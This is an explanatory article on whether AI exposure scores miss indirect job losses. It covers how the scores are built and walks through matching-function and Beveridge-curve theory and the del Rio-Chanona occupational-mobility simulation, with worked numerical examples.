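# Do AI exposure scores miss indirect job losses? Job matching, the Beveridge curve and moves between occupations

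## What AI exposure scores measure, and what an indirect job loss is

An AI exposure score is a numerical estimate of how much of an occupation's work a given technology could do or speed up. Economists derive these scores from descriptions of what people do in each job, and governments and international bodies use them to judge which workers AI is likely to affect. Critics object that each score describes one occupation on its own, while people who lose their jobs look for work in other occupations. As a result, a worker whose tasks no machine can do may face more competition for each opening.

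del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, a study from Oxford, illustrated the complaint with the statistical technician and the childcare worker. A much-quoted score puts the probability that software could replace technicians above 0.6 and the figure for childcare workers below 0.2, so the technician looks like the one to worry about. But a technician who loses the job has skills that fit a range of safer occupations with growing demand. Childcare is an occupation that many people displaced from elsewhere could enter. In the Oxford group's simulation, long-term unemployment (27 weeks or more) rose among childcare workers and fell among technicians. That is the output of a model and not something that happened to real childcare workers, but the reasoning is easy to follow without the simulation.

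Whether it counts against the scores depends on what their makers set out to measure.

### How researchers build the scores

Three scores come up often in this debate. All are based on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks, abilities and working conditions of roughly a thousand occupations.

In *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that didn't involve one of three bottlenecks. These were perception and manipulation (such as finding and handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered home), creative intelligence, and social intelligence (which covers negotiation, persuasion and care). Experts read task descriptions for 70 occupations and judged whether each occupation could be automated within about two decades.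 Frey and Osborne trained a statistical classifier on those 70 judgments, with nine O\*NET variables as inputs, and used it to give all 702 occupations in their data a "probability of computerisation". They estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk.

The 47% figure has often been repeated without its original context. The probability behind it concerns what is technically possible. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, what employers automate also depends on cost and institutions, and a probability of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the jobs will go, though they say they treat it that way in their own simulation for simplicity. Frey and Osborne also expected that in many occupations computers would take over some tasks and leave people more time for the rest. In the small economic model behind their score, cheaper computing pushes workers out of the tasks that computers can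 do and into the tasks that they cannot. Frey and Osborne therefore did assume that displaced people go somewhere, but their score has no term for the people already working there, such as the childcare worker.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, rated work activities rather than whole occupations. O\*NET breaks jobs down into 2,069 detailed work activities, many of them shared by several occupations. Crowd workers rated each activity against 23 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten people scored each activity, according to a set of slides on the project, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. The statements cover, among other things, whether the actions and results of a task can be measured well enough for a machine to learn the link between them. The researchers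 combined the activity ratings into scores for 18,156 tasks. They then combined the task scores, weighted by importance, to measure the suitability of 964 occupations for machine learning.

These scores differ little between occupations. The mean is 3.47 and the standard deviation only 0.11, with massage therapists lowest at 2.78 and concierges tied for highest at 3.90. Scores for tasks within a single occupation vary far more, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning can fully automate few jobs, if any, and that firms will mostly reshuffle tasks between jobs. Their rubric covers only technical feasibility, not the economic, legal and cultural factors that affect whether firms adopt a technology, and they called the effect on wages and employment ambiguous.

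Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led from OpenAI, built the score that most current work uses. It rests on one test. Could a worker of average skill, with access to a language model (software such as ChatGPT that reads and writes text), finish the task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about? Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, each applied the test and sorted tasks into classes:

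- E0, no exposure: the model cannot halve the time. Adjusting or repairing faulty products after an inspection falls here, because more than half of the task needs hands.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone can halve it. The rubric's example is a computer scientist applying theory to create new technology.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone cannot halve the time, but someone could build a tool on top of it that would. Booking restaurant tables and prescribing allergy medication both land here.

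A separate label, E3, marks tasks that need image capabilities, and the researchers fold it into E2 in their analysis. Three occupation scores follow from the labels. Writing E1 and E2 for the shares of an occupation's tasks in each class,

α = E1, β = E1 + 0.5 × E2, ζ = E1 + E2.

Most later users take β. The half-weight is meant as an allowance for the extra investment that the software would require.

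For example, GPT-4's labels gave court reporters and simultaneous captioners an α of 92.9% and a β of 96.4%, counting every task equally. The shortest task list that produces both scores has fourteen tasks, thirteen in E1 and one in E2. These counts are inferred from the two percentages, and a list of 28 tasks split the same way would give the same scores. With fourteen tasks, α is 13/14, or 92.9%. β counts the E2 task as half, which gives 13.5/14, or 96.4%, and ζ counts it fully, which gives 14/14. For many of their other results, Eloundou and colleagues count a task that O\*NET lists as "core" twice as heavily as a "supplemental" one, which changes such scores slightly.

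Court reporting's score of 96.4% means that nearly all of its tasks passed the time-halving test, not that AI can take over that share of the work. If reporters work twice as fast, courts might employ half as many of them or order twice as many transcripts, and the score is the same in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects" and did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology. They also acknowledged that their raters knew language models better than they knew the occupations, that the 50% threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and that the analysis would largely fail if jobs do not break down into separate tasks. Their main result was that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

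The three scores can disagree sharply about the same job. Frey and Osborne picked dishwashers as an occupation that computers could readily take over and public relations specialists as one protected by social intelligence. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks for dishwashers, while their human raters gave public relations specialists a β of 80.6%. Animal scientists have the second-lowest suitability for machine learning in the 2018 study and one of the five highest human-rated β scores in 2023. These differences need not be mistakes, because Frey and Osborne had robots and pattern recognition in mind, not language models. But calling an occupation "exposed to AI" means little without naming the technology and the year.

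### Stretching the 2023 score

Researchers and officials now use the 2023 score for purposes its makers did not design it for. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, traces the score through later work on AI and jobs. Policymakers want to know which workers need protection, which regions are at risk and how labour markets will adjust, but the score covers only one early-2023 model, American job descriptions and tasks taken one by one. Lund and colleagues argue that these limits compound as people apply the score further from its original setting. A Danish study had to drop every occupation without a clean counterpart in the American classification. O\*NET has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who help build AI systems.

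Papers also sometimes define exposure loosely. In their summary, Lund and colleagues describe it as the percentage of tasks that a language-model tool "can assist with", which is a much easier test to meet than halving the time a task takes, though they give the full rule a few pages later. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, is more careful. It uses the GPT-4 version of β as its main language-model measure and states explicitly that β does not record whether workers complete tasks with AI.

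Exposure measures based on what people actually do with AI can still depend on the 2023 ratings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published one such measure, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure models, a task gets a zero in this measure if Claude users bring it up too rarely or if its 2023 β is below 0.5. So a task that GPT-4 rated E0 in 2023 stays at zero however many people now use Claude for it. Results also depend on when the usage data were collected. In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), the coefficient linking Claude use in an occupation to its officially projected job growth was +43 with data from December 2024 and −68 with data from February 2026, in the paper's units. Only the later figure is statistically significant by the usual standard.

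### How many workers are exposed?

The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024 estimated that language models alone could affect more than half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs. Counting current and likely future software raised the share to just over 46%. Both figures are valid under their own assumptions, and they differ only in whether they count that software, some of which may never be built.

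In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied this choice systematically. They replaced the fixed half-weight on software-dependent tasks with a weight that can range from 0 to 1, then counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, using both the 2023 GPT-4 labels and a new index. To build the index, they had seven openly available models rate 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. The models were given recent news and research passages and told to assume a 2026 AI system that can browse the web and use office software. The researchers then weighted the models' ratings to fit observed Claude use.

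| Weight on tasks that need added software | Workers above 0.5, 2023 labels (millions) | Workers above 0.5, 2026 index (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels held fixed, changing the weight on software-dependent tasks moves the count of exposed workers from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, or very roughly from 4% to 57% of the workers covered. The count is so sensitive in the middle of the range because GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the software-dependent classes and under 14% in E1. At the usual weight, an occupation made up entirely of software-dependent tasks scores exactly 0.5, so labelling one task E1 instead puts the occupation above the threshold. In the table, the 2026 index gives more exposed workers than the 2023 labels if only direct exposure counts, but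 far fewer if software gets full credit. Mouchel and colleagues regard the weight as a judgement about what the index is for, which no further data on AI will settle. That seems right for a count of workers exposed today, but evidence on how quickly firms build the tools would surely help with a forecast.

Scores for individual occupations also change. Court reporters score 0.96 under the 2023 labels but 0.21 in the new index, where each model had to split a task into steps and label it by the step that takes most of the time. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also gave data entry keyers and information security analysts lower scores than the 2023 study did.

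Scores also vary with the AI model doing the rating, though how much is unclear. Lund and colleagues cite a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and their mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric, built around reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and found much less disagreement. Its three raters produced occupation averages of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 and ranked occupations almost identically. Mouchel and colleagues also find that the order of occupations stays mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between their index and the 2023 labels at the usual weight, although it drops to 0.54 when only direct exposure counts. It is therefore reasonable to use these scores to sort occupations into more and less exposed, but not to quote a number of exposed workers without giving the weight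 used.

### Direct and indirect job loss

Better raters and agreed weights would not solve the childcare worker's problem. Frey and Osborne's nine variables, the 23 statements and the time-halving test all describe the work, but not who else could do it or how many of those people will soon need a job.

A direct job loss is a job lost in the occupation whose tasks employers automate. The person who held it is a displaced worker, someone who loses a job because demand for that job fell. An indirect job loss is a job lost, or not obtained, because workers displaced from other occupations compete for it. Automation can also affect people outside the automated occupation because displaced workers spend less, suppliers lose or gain orders, and cheaper products can create new demand for labour. The subject here is competition for jobs.

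Tracing that competition requires data on how workers move between occupations. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues built an occupational mobility network from records of Americans who changed occupation between 2010 and 2017. Each of its 464 points is an occupation, and the weight of the link from occupation *i* to occupation *j* is the probability that a worker in *i* who changes jobs moves to *j*. This weight is (1 − *r*) × P_ij, where *r* is the probability that a job changer stays in the same occupation and P_ij is the probability that someone leaving *i* goes to *j*. The weights depend on direction, since a common move one way may be rare in reverse.

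An example with three occupations and invented numbers shows how indirect job losses happen. Of 100 typists who change jobs, 50 take another typing job, 45 go into childcare and 5 go into roofing. Employers then automate typing, so 100 typists lose their jobs and no typing vacancies remain. They apply for jobs in the other two occupations in the same proportions as before, 90 in childcare and 10 in roofing. Each of those occupations has 50 openings and 60 applicants of its own, and employers choose at random. Without the typists, 50 of the 60 childcare applicants would be hired. When the typists apply too, 150 people compete for the 50 jobs and only about 20 of the original 60 are hired, which makes 30 indirect job losses. The same calculation for roofing gives about 7. The results would be the same even if childcare and roofing both had exposure scores of zero.

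For comparison, economists use a complete network, in which every worker can move equally easily to every occupation. In that network, the typists would split evenly, 50 to each occupation, and childcare workers and roofers would each have about 23 indirect job losses. The typists would also get about 45 of the 100 openings instead of 37, so who loses out depends on the shape of the network.

The example also shows that indirect losses do not simply add to direct ones. Employers fill all 100 openings in every version, so the number of people without work rises by 100, the same as the number of typists who lost their jobs. In the version with the thick arrow, 63 of those extra people are typists and 37 are childcare workers and roofers. Adding 100 direct losses to 37 indirect ones would count some of the harm twice. No employer dismisses a childcare worker. The indirect losses fall on people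 looking for work, who cannot know that they would have got the job if the typists had not applied. The total rises above 100 only if some openings stay empty. This can happen through what economists call mismatch, for instance when so few typists try roofing that a roofing firm finds nobody while the queue for childcare jobs grows.

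## Theory: job matching and the Beveridge curve

Every labour market has unfilled jobs and unemployed people at the same time. One reason is a mismatch between occupations, like that between the roofing firm without applicants and the childcare centre with a queue. Another is that employers and job seekers need time to find each other, even within one trade in one town. Peter Diamond, Christopher Pissarides and Dale Mortensen built the standard theory of unemployment on this observation, in papers published between 1982 and 1994. Elsby, Michaels and Ratner (2015) survey the field in *The Beveridge Curve*, setting out the theory and a fairly long list of things it fails to explain.

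### The matching function

The theory does not follow individual searches. It treats hiring a little like production, with unemployed people and vacancies as the inputs and hires as the output:

H = m × U^a × V^(1−a)

H is the number of hires in a month, U the number of unemployed people and V the number of vacancies. The multiplier m is matching efficiency, or how many hires a market produces from a given U and V. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and is the percentage rise in hires when unemployment rises by 1%. With a = 0.5 and m = 0.5, a market with 100 unemployed people and 100 vacancies produces 0.5 × 10 × 10 = 50 hires.

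The conventional value of a is near 0.5. Blanchard and Diamond (1989) fitted the formula to US data for 1968 to 1981 and found a strong, stable relation, with exponents of 0.4 on unemployment and 0.6 on vacancies. According to Elsby and colleagues, the leading estimates put a between 0.4 and 0.7. The main weakness is the measure of V. Up to 40% of hires in a typical month happen at workplaces that reported no vacancy at the end of the previous month. Employers had advertised and filled perhaps two-thirds of those jobs between surveys, but the rest may never have met the survey's definition of a vacancy.

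The formula can also be used to estimate how much job seekers compete with each other. Suppose 10 more unemployed people arrive in the market above and vacancies stay at 100. Hires rise from 50 to about 52.4. If everyone has the same chance, the newcomers get 4.8 of those jobs and the original 100 people get 47.7, 2.3 fewer than before. So about half of the jobs the newcomers get would otherwise have gone to people who were already looking. In general, this share is close to 1 − a when there are few newcomers. In the typist example the share was 100%, because employers filled every opening whoever applied. The amount of indirect job loss therefore depends partly on how many vacancies would otherwise have stayed open.

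### From hires to a curve

Let u be unemployment and v vacancies, both as shares of the labour force. (Official vacancy rates divide by the number of jobs, which makes little difference here.) Let s be the separation rate, the share of employed people who lose or leave their job in a month. Then s(1 − u) people enter unemployment each month and m × u^a × v^(1−a) leave it by finding work. Unemployment holds steady when the two flows are equal:

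s(1 − u) = m × u^a × v^(1−a)

Barlevy, Faberman and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifting Reasons for Beveridge-Curve Shifts*, compare unemployment to the water in a bathtub. People losing jobs are the water from the tap, and job openings determine how far the plug is lifted. For any position of the plug, the water settles at one level. The Beveridge curve is the set of all such pairs of openings and unemployment. It is named after William Beveridge, the British economist who argued in 1944 that vacancies matter for unemployment. He never drew the curve, but the economists Dow and Dicks-Mireaux did in 1958.

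When a = 0.5, the equation rearranges to v = (s/m)² × (1 − u)²/u. The right-hand side gets smaller as u grows, so the curve slopes down. The same balance can be written as u = s/(s + f), where f is the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find work in a month. This rate is f = m × (v/u)^(1−a), where v/u is market tightness, or vacancies per unemployed person.

With 2% of employed people losing or leaving their job each month, the curve passes through these points:

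| Vacancies, % of labour force | Unemployment when m = 0.5 | Unemployment when m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 10.1% |

Going down a column is a movement along the curve. Employers advertise fewer jobs and unemployment rises, though the market matches workers to jobs as well as before. Each further one-point fall in the vacancy rate raises unemployment by more than the last. The fall from 5% to 4% adds 0.7 points to unemployment, and the fall from 3% to 2% adds 2.1. Going from the middle column to the right-hand one is a shift of the curve. Employers advertise as many jobs as before, but unemployment is higher.

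### Why the curve moves or shifts

In the theory, employers keep posting vacancies until the expected cost of filling one equals the expected profit from a filled job. In an ordinary recession, workers' output is suddenly worth less, so fewer vacancies are worth posting and the economy slides down its existing curve. Other changes, such as lower matching efficiency or more separations, shift the curve itself. People entering the labour force can also shift it, because unemployment rises while they search and firms post more jobs now that hiring is cheaper. *The U.S. Labor Market* (2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, sorts disturbances into "sliders" and "shifters" in this way.

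Different events can give the same unemployment rate. In the table, vacancies of 4% and an efficiency of 0.4 give a rate of 5.6%. With efficiency still at 0.5, the rate would also be 5.6% if vacancies fell to about 2.6%, or if vacancies stayed at 4% and the separation rate rose from 2% to 2.5%. Vacancy data would show the fall in vacancies, but they cannot distinguish lower efficiency from more separations, because s and m enter the curve only as the ratio s/m, which is 0.05 in both cases. Distinguishing them requires data on flows. The job-finding rate would be 34% if efficiency had fallen and 42% if separations had risen.

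Barlevy and colleagues likewise argue that the US unemployment and vacancy rates alone don't show why the curve shifted. From 1970 the curve moved right by about 3 percentage points of unemployment, and by the 2000s it was to the left of where it had started. They trace this to separations and new entrants. The baby boomers were young and changed jobs often, and many women were joining the labour force, with careers that were at first less continuous. After the Great Recession of 2007–09 the curve moved out again, but this time the flow into unemployment soon returned to normal while the flow out of it stayed low. When Elsby and colleagues recalculated the curve with the flow into unemployment held constant, the 1970s shift disappeared and the one after 2009 became larger.

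The table also simplifies by holding vacancies at 4%. When matching gets worse, each vacancy takes longer to fill and costs more, so employers post fewer, which raises unemployment further. Elsby and colleagues find that, for reasonable parameter values, the outward shift of the curve outweighs this effect, so vacancies and unemployment both end up higher. But the two effects on vacancies can nearly cancel. In April 2020, when US unemployment reached 14.7%, the job openings rate barely fell, although demand for labour had collapsed. A steady vacancy rate is therefore weak evidence that demand is steady.

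### Measuring mismatch

Matching efficiency may be low because unemployed people and vacancies are in different occupations. Suppose the market with 100 unemployed people, 100 vacancies and 50 hires is divided into two occupations, one with 80 of the unemployed people and 20 of the vacancies, and the other with 20 and 80. Each occupation produces 0.5 × √(80 × 20) = 20 hires, so total hires fall from 50 to 40. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that m had fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, though nobody has become worse at searching or hiring.

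This is the fall in efficiency shown in the table. If the split persists, with separations at 2% and vacancies at 4%, unemployment rises from 3.7% to 5.6%. About half of the rise comes directly from losing a fifth of hires, which cuts the job-finding rate from 52% to 42% and would on its own put unemployment at 4.6%. The rest comes from the extra unemployed people competing for the same vacancies, which lowers the job-finding rate further, to 34%.

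Jackman and Roper (1987), in *Structural Unemployment*, proposed defining structural unemployment in this way, by its effect on hiring. If the formula is the same in every sector, total hires are highest when every sector has the same number of vacancies per unemployed person, and the shortfall from that maximum measures mismatch. They applied this measure to Britain, where unemployment was then very high, and found that mismatch had risen between industries but not between regions. Evidence from other countries also suggested that mismatch was a poor explanation for the growth in unemployment. Wood (1988), in *How Much Unemployment Is Structural?*, replied that the calculations might seriously understate the problem, for reasons ranging from poor data to the behaviour of the wider economy.

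Şahin, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Mismatch Unemployment*, revived the method with much better data. Their index is the fraction of hires that a market loses because people are looking in the wrong sectors. In its simplest form, with U_i and V_i for the unemployed people and vacancies in sector i,

M = 1 − Σ (V_i/V)^(1−a) × (U_i/U)^a

In the example, each occupation contributes √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 to the sum, so M = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The benchmark is the allocation chosen by an imaginary planner who can move unemployed people freely between sectors. In fuller versions of the index, sectors can differ in productivity, matching efficiency and job security, and the planner sends more people to the better ones. The index does not change if a recession cuts vacancies by the same proportion in every sector, so it helps separate mismatch from a general slump.

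Between 2006 and October 2009 the US unemployment rate rose by 5.4 percentage points. Şahin and colleagues attribute about 0.75 of those points to mismatch across industries, and 1.6, a little under a third of the rise, to mismatch across detailed occupation groups. People who stay in a declining sector also make it easier to hire there, so firms open some of their vacancies in the wrong sector. Şahin and colleagues estimate that this adds half a point at most. Mismatch rose sharply in the recession and fell steadily during 2010.

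They describe these figures as upper bounds, because retraining and moving house are costly and even a sensible planner would leave some people where they are. The figures are upper bounds only for a given set of categories, since the index can only grow as the categories become finer. Coarse categories therefore hide mismatch, which gives some support to Wood. The index also misses mismatch within a category. Şahin and colleagues give the example of web developers in Santa Clara county, who may have plenty of web development vacancies nearby but lack the newer skills that employers want.

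The typist example shows a more basic problem with using the mismatch index to study indirect job losses. Counting everyone in the occupation they last worked in, as Şahin and colleagues do at first, gives an index of 0.26. Counting them where they apply gives about 0.02, and in the complete network the index is exactly zero. Yet there were 37 indirect job losses when the typists mostly chose childcare and about 45 in the complete network. Easier movement between occupations lowers mismatch but raises indirect job losses, because it spreads the same shortage of jobs over more people. A low mismatch index is therefore no evidence that displacement has left workers in other occupations unharmed.

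### Does uneven growth show that workers are moving?

A simpler approach is to look at employment itself. If some industries are shrinking while others grow, people must be moving between them, and some will be out of work on the way. David Lilien made this argument in 1982. He measured how unevenly industries grow with a statistic called sigma, the spread of their employment growth rates around the average, with larger industries counting for more:

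σ = √[ Σ (E_i/E) × (g_i − g)² ]

Here E_i/E is an industry's share of employment, g_i is the growth rate of its employment and g is the growth rate of total employment. In the postwar United States, σ was high when unemployment was high. Lilien concluded that shifts in demand between sectors caused half or more of the cyclical swings in unemployment. If so, governments could do little about those swings by supporting total spending.

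Abraham and Katz (1984), in *Cyclical Unemployment*, showed that recessions alone can produce the same correlation. Invented numbers for two sectors of equal size illustrate their argument. Service employment grows by 3% in a normal year, and by half a percentage point more or less for every percent that national output gains or loses against its trend. For manufacturing, the figures are 1% and one and a half percentage points.

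| Output against its trend | Services growth | Manufacturing growth | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 2% | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| No change | 3% | 1% | 1 |
| Loses 2% | 2% | −2% | 2 |

Here, what people want to buy has changed only along the steady trends, yet σ is highest in the bad year because the slow-growing sector is also the one that recessions hit hardest. The same result follows if sectors merely differ in their sensitivity to recessions and if downturns are steeper than recoveries. Abraham and Katz found that both conditions held in the American data. They then simulated employment in eleven sectors from 1951 to 1982, letting only total output move it away from trend. The correlation between σ and the unemployment rate was 0.29 in the simulation and 0.28 in the actual data.

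Abraham and Katz used vacancies to decide between the two accounts. If demand is moving between sectors, the growing sectors should be advertising, so vacancies should rise with σ. If demand is falling everywhere, vacancies should fall as σ rises. Under Lilien's account the Beveridge curve should therefore shift, whereas a recession should move the economy along it. Using an index of newspaper help-wanted advertisements, the best measure available then, they found that vacancies fell when σ rose. They concluded that shifts between sectors had not been an important source of the cyclical swings. Blanchard and Diamond reached much the same view in *The Aggregate Matching Function* (1989).

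The vacancy test is less decisive than it looked, because it assumes that employers respond quickly with new openings. Elsby and colleagues describe a model by Coles and Moghaddasi Kelishomi in which creating a vacancy requires an outlay that not every firm will make. In that model, after a burst of job losses, unemployed people fill existing openings faster than employers replace them. Unemployment rises and vacancies fall, as in a slump in demand, even though the only shock was a rise in separations. Given only the actual history of US job losses, the model reproduces quite closely how both rates usually move in recessions. Displaced workers could use up the openings in other occupations in the same way, and the result would look like weak demand.

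Brainard and Cutler, in *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered*, measured shifts between industries by how far their stock-market returns diverged. They attributed about 40% of unemployment on average to reallocation, but found that recessions better explained much of its variation over time. So Lilien's mechanism is probably real, but he probably overstated its importance. Similarly, if employment in AI-exposed occupations falls behind the rest, AI may not be the cause, because those occupations may also suffer more in a downturn or have already been in decline.

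### The loops after recessions

Monthly data, plotted with unemployment on the horizontal axis and vacancies on the vertical axis, tend to trace an anticlockwise loop rather than follow a single line. In a downturn, vacancies fall first and unemployment follows, so the path goes down and then to the right. In the recovery, vacancies rise while unemployment is still high, so the path goes up before it turns back to the left. For any given vacancy rate, unemployment is higher in the recovery than in the downturn.

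One reading of an outward shift in the Beveridge curve is that the labour market has changed structurally. On this reading, the recession destroyed jobs in some occupations, the new jobs are in others, and matching is now worse. Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* (2014) reprints a summary of a lecture by Peter Diamond, who noted that economists had routinely read outward shifts this way since at least 1958. If this reading is right, extra spending can bring unemployment down only part of the way.

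Alternatively, the business cycle alone could produce the loop, because unemployment takes time to respond. The matching function shows this in the 3.7% case, with efficiency at 0.5 and separations at 2%. Suppose vacancies fall from 4% of the labour force to 3%, then to 2%, then return to 3%, staying at each new level for three months. Unemployment is 4.3% at the end of the first spell at 3% and 5.1% at the end of the second. Nothing structural has changed, but each spell ends before unemployment reaches the level where it would settle. The simulation by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also produced anticlockwise loops from a business cycle alone.

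A lag of this kind cannot explain a curve that stays shifted outward for years. Elsby and colleagues estimate that American unemployment closes around half of any gap to its resting point within a month, so the loops should be narrow when vacancies change gradually. The outward shift after the Great Recession lasted much longer than that. Matching efficiency had clearly fallen, but not necessarily because jobs and workers were in different places. Hiring had slowed in all parts of the economy, and when Elsby and colleagues removed the effect of mismatch between industries, the curve moved inward during the recession but essentially none of the lasting shift disappeared.

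The other possible explanations for the shift are also partly cyclical. In a weak job market, firms put less effort into filling each vacancy and become choosier. Barlevy and colleagues report estimates that this accounted for about 2 percentage points of the unemployment rate in 2010 and 1 point in 2012. Employed people looking for a better job also compete with the unemployed, and by a rough calculation in the survey, this competition could explain a quarter of the shift between 2009 and 2012. Abraham, Haltiwanger and Rendell (2026) conclude in *Decomposing Shifts in the Beveridge Curve* that much of the apparent change in matching efficiency is a change in who is searching.

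Long spells without work may matter too. Just after the recession, Americans who had been unemployed for more than 27 weeks were about half as likely to leave unemployment in a given month as those in their first five weeks. This could mean that long-term unemployment reduces people's chances of finding work, in which case a temporary slump has lasting effects. Or it could mean only that the people with the best chances leave first. Elsby and colleagues cite evidence from household surveys that the rate of leaving unemployment seems to fall with time only among people waiting for their old employer to recall them, which favours the second explanation.

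On this record, the business cycle usually produces an outward loop in the Beveridge curve after a recession even without technological change, so such a loop is weak evidence that technology has made people's skills obsolete.

### Consequences for exposure scores

In the theory, a job seeker's monthly chance of finding a job in occupation i is m × (V_i/U_i)^(1−a). In the split market above, that chance is 25% in the occupation with 80 unemployed people and 20 vacancies, and 100% in the other. An exposure score includes neither V_i nor U_i, so the two occupations could have identical scores even though a worker who lost a job would need about four months on average to find another in the first occupation and one month in the second.

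At best, an exposure score helps predict which occupations will lose vacancies and have more separations. Estimating the harm to workers also requires knowing how many openings remain in those occupations and in others they could enter, and how many other people are competing for them.

The Beveridge curve includes vacancies but does not fill this gap. If the two occupations in the example were swapped, so that the 80 unemployed people were in the other one, total unemployment, vacancies and hires would not change. The economy would be at the same point on the same curve, but a different group of workers would struggle to find jobs. Mismatch can also rise without shifting the curve. In a model by Robert Shimer that Elsby and colleagues discuss, each local market has either idle workers or unfilled jobs, never both. A fall in total demand leaves more markets with idle workers, so mismatch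 rises, but the economy moves along a stable curve. Şahin and colleagues think the model fits less well with the short duration of most vacancies, two to four weeks, but they concede that settling the question would take better data.

Occupation-level data would help but are hard to get. The main US vacancy survey, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, covers about 16,000 workplaces a month and does not ask about occupations, because that would take a larger sample and a more demanding questionnaire. Şahin and colleagues instead used online job advertisements to measure vacancies and a household survey to count the unemployed people in each occupation. The household survey reached only about 4,600 unemployed people in an average month, too few to break them down by occupation as finely as the advertisements allow. It also records the last job people held, not the jobs they are applying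 for.

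## Simulation: workers moving between US occupations

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had no records of where unemployed people apply for jobs, so they simulated the applications. They added rules for dismissing and hiring people to the occupational mobility network described earlier, then followed a simulated workforce through 30 years of automation. The claim that childcare workers could do worse than statistical technicians comes from this simulation, so its reliability depends on those rules.

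### Separations, applications and hires

At any moment, the simulation keeps three numbers for each of the network's 464 occupations: the people employed in it (e), the unemployed people whose last job was in it (u) and its vacancies (v). Time moves in steps of 6.75 weeks. For occupation i, each step changes the numbers like this:

new e = e − separations from i + hires into i

new u = u + separations from i − people last employed in i who find work anywhere

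new v = v + vacancies opened in i − hires into i

When an unemployed typist takes a job in childcare, unemployment among typists falls by one, employment in childcare rises by one, and childcare vacancies fall by one.

In each step of the simulation, an employed person has a 1.6% chance of losing or leaving their job, and employers open 1.2 vacancies for every 100 employees. These rates are the same in every occupation and don't depend on demand. Further separations and vacancies depend on target demand, the number of jobs employers want in an occupation, which the researchers set as an input. If an occupation has more jobs, filled and open, than its target, employers dismiss enough people to close about 16% of the gap in each step. If it has fewer, they open enough vacancies to close the same share.

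Suppose an occupation has 980 employees and 20 vacancies, and its target falls from 1,000 to 900. Expected separations in the next step rise from about 16 to about 31. Employers still open about 12 vacancies, because the basic rate doesn't depend on the target, so workers can find jobs even in a shrinking occupation.

Every unemployed person sends one application per step. The chance that someone from occupation i applies to occupation j is

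q_ij = v_j × A_ij / Σ_l (v_l × A_il)

where A_ij is the weight of the link from i to j. People therefore follow the paths that earlier job changers took, but they lean towards occupations with more openings. In the earlier typist example, the links were 0.5 to typing, 0.45 to childcare and 0.05 to roofing. With 10 vacancies in typing and 50 in each of the others, the chances are 17%, 75% and 8%. When the last typing vacancy goes, they become 0%, 90% and 10%, which is the split that the example used. If roofing firms then raised their openings from 50 to 150, a quarter of the typists would apply there.

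Within an occupation, each applicant picks one vacancy at random. An employer with several applicants hires one of them at random, and an employer with none waits for the next step. With s applicants and v vacancies, the chance that nobody picks a particular vacancy is (1 − 1/v)^s, or roughly e^(−s/v), so

expected hires ≈ v × (1 − e^(−s/v))

If 20 people apply for 20 vacancies, some vacancies attract two or three applicants and others none. Employers make about 12.6 hires, so each applicant has a 63% chance of getting a job. If 20 people displaced from other occupations also apply, hires rise to about 17.3, but each of the 40 applicants has a 43% chance. The original 20 then get about 8.6 jobs, four fewer than before. As in the typist example, this could happen in an occupation whose own exposure score is zero.

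Of the jobs that the newcomers get, 46% would otherwise have gone to people who were already there, much as with the standard matching function. The effect also builds up over the four steps that make 27 weeks, the threshold for long-term unemployment. If the queues stayed as they are, 1.8% of applicants would still have no job after four steps in the less crowded case, and 10.4% in the more crowded one. A moderate change in competition can therefore multiply long-term unemployment, which helps explain the large percentages in some of the results below.

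### Fitting the model to one business cycle

The researchers had no records detailed enough to estimate these rates for each occupation, so they fitted them to the national Beveridge curve between December 2007 and 2018. *Automation and occupational mobility*, an early version of the study by del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), describes the procedure. They made target demand rise and fall as a smooth wave, by the same proportion in every occupation. They judged by eye that the 11 years covered about three-quarters of a cycle, which makes a full cycle 14.6 years. Then they searched for the wave height, step length and two basic rates that made the simulated loop overlap most with the real one. In the best fit, target demand swung 6.5% either way, with the step length and rates given above.

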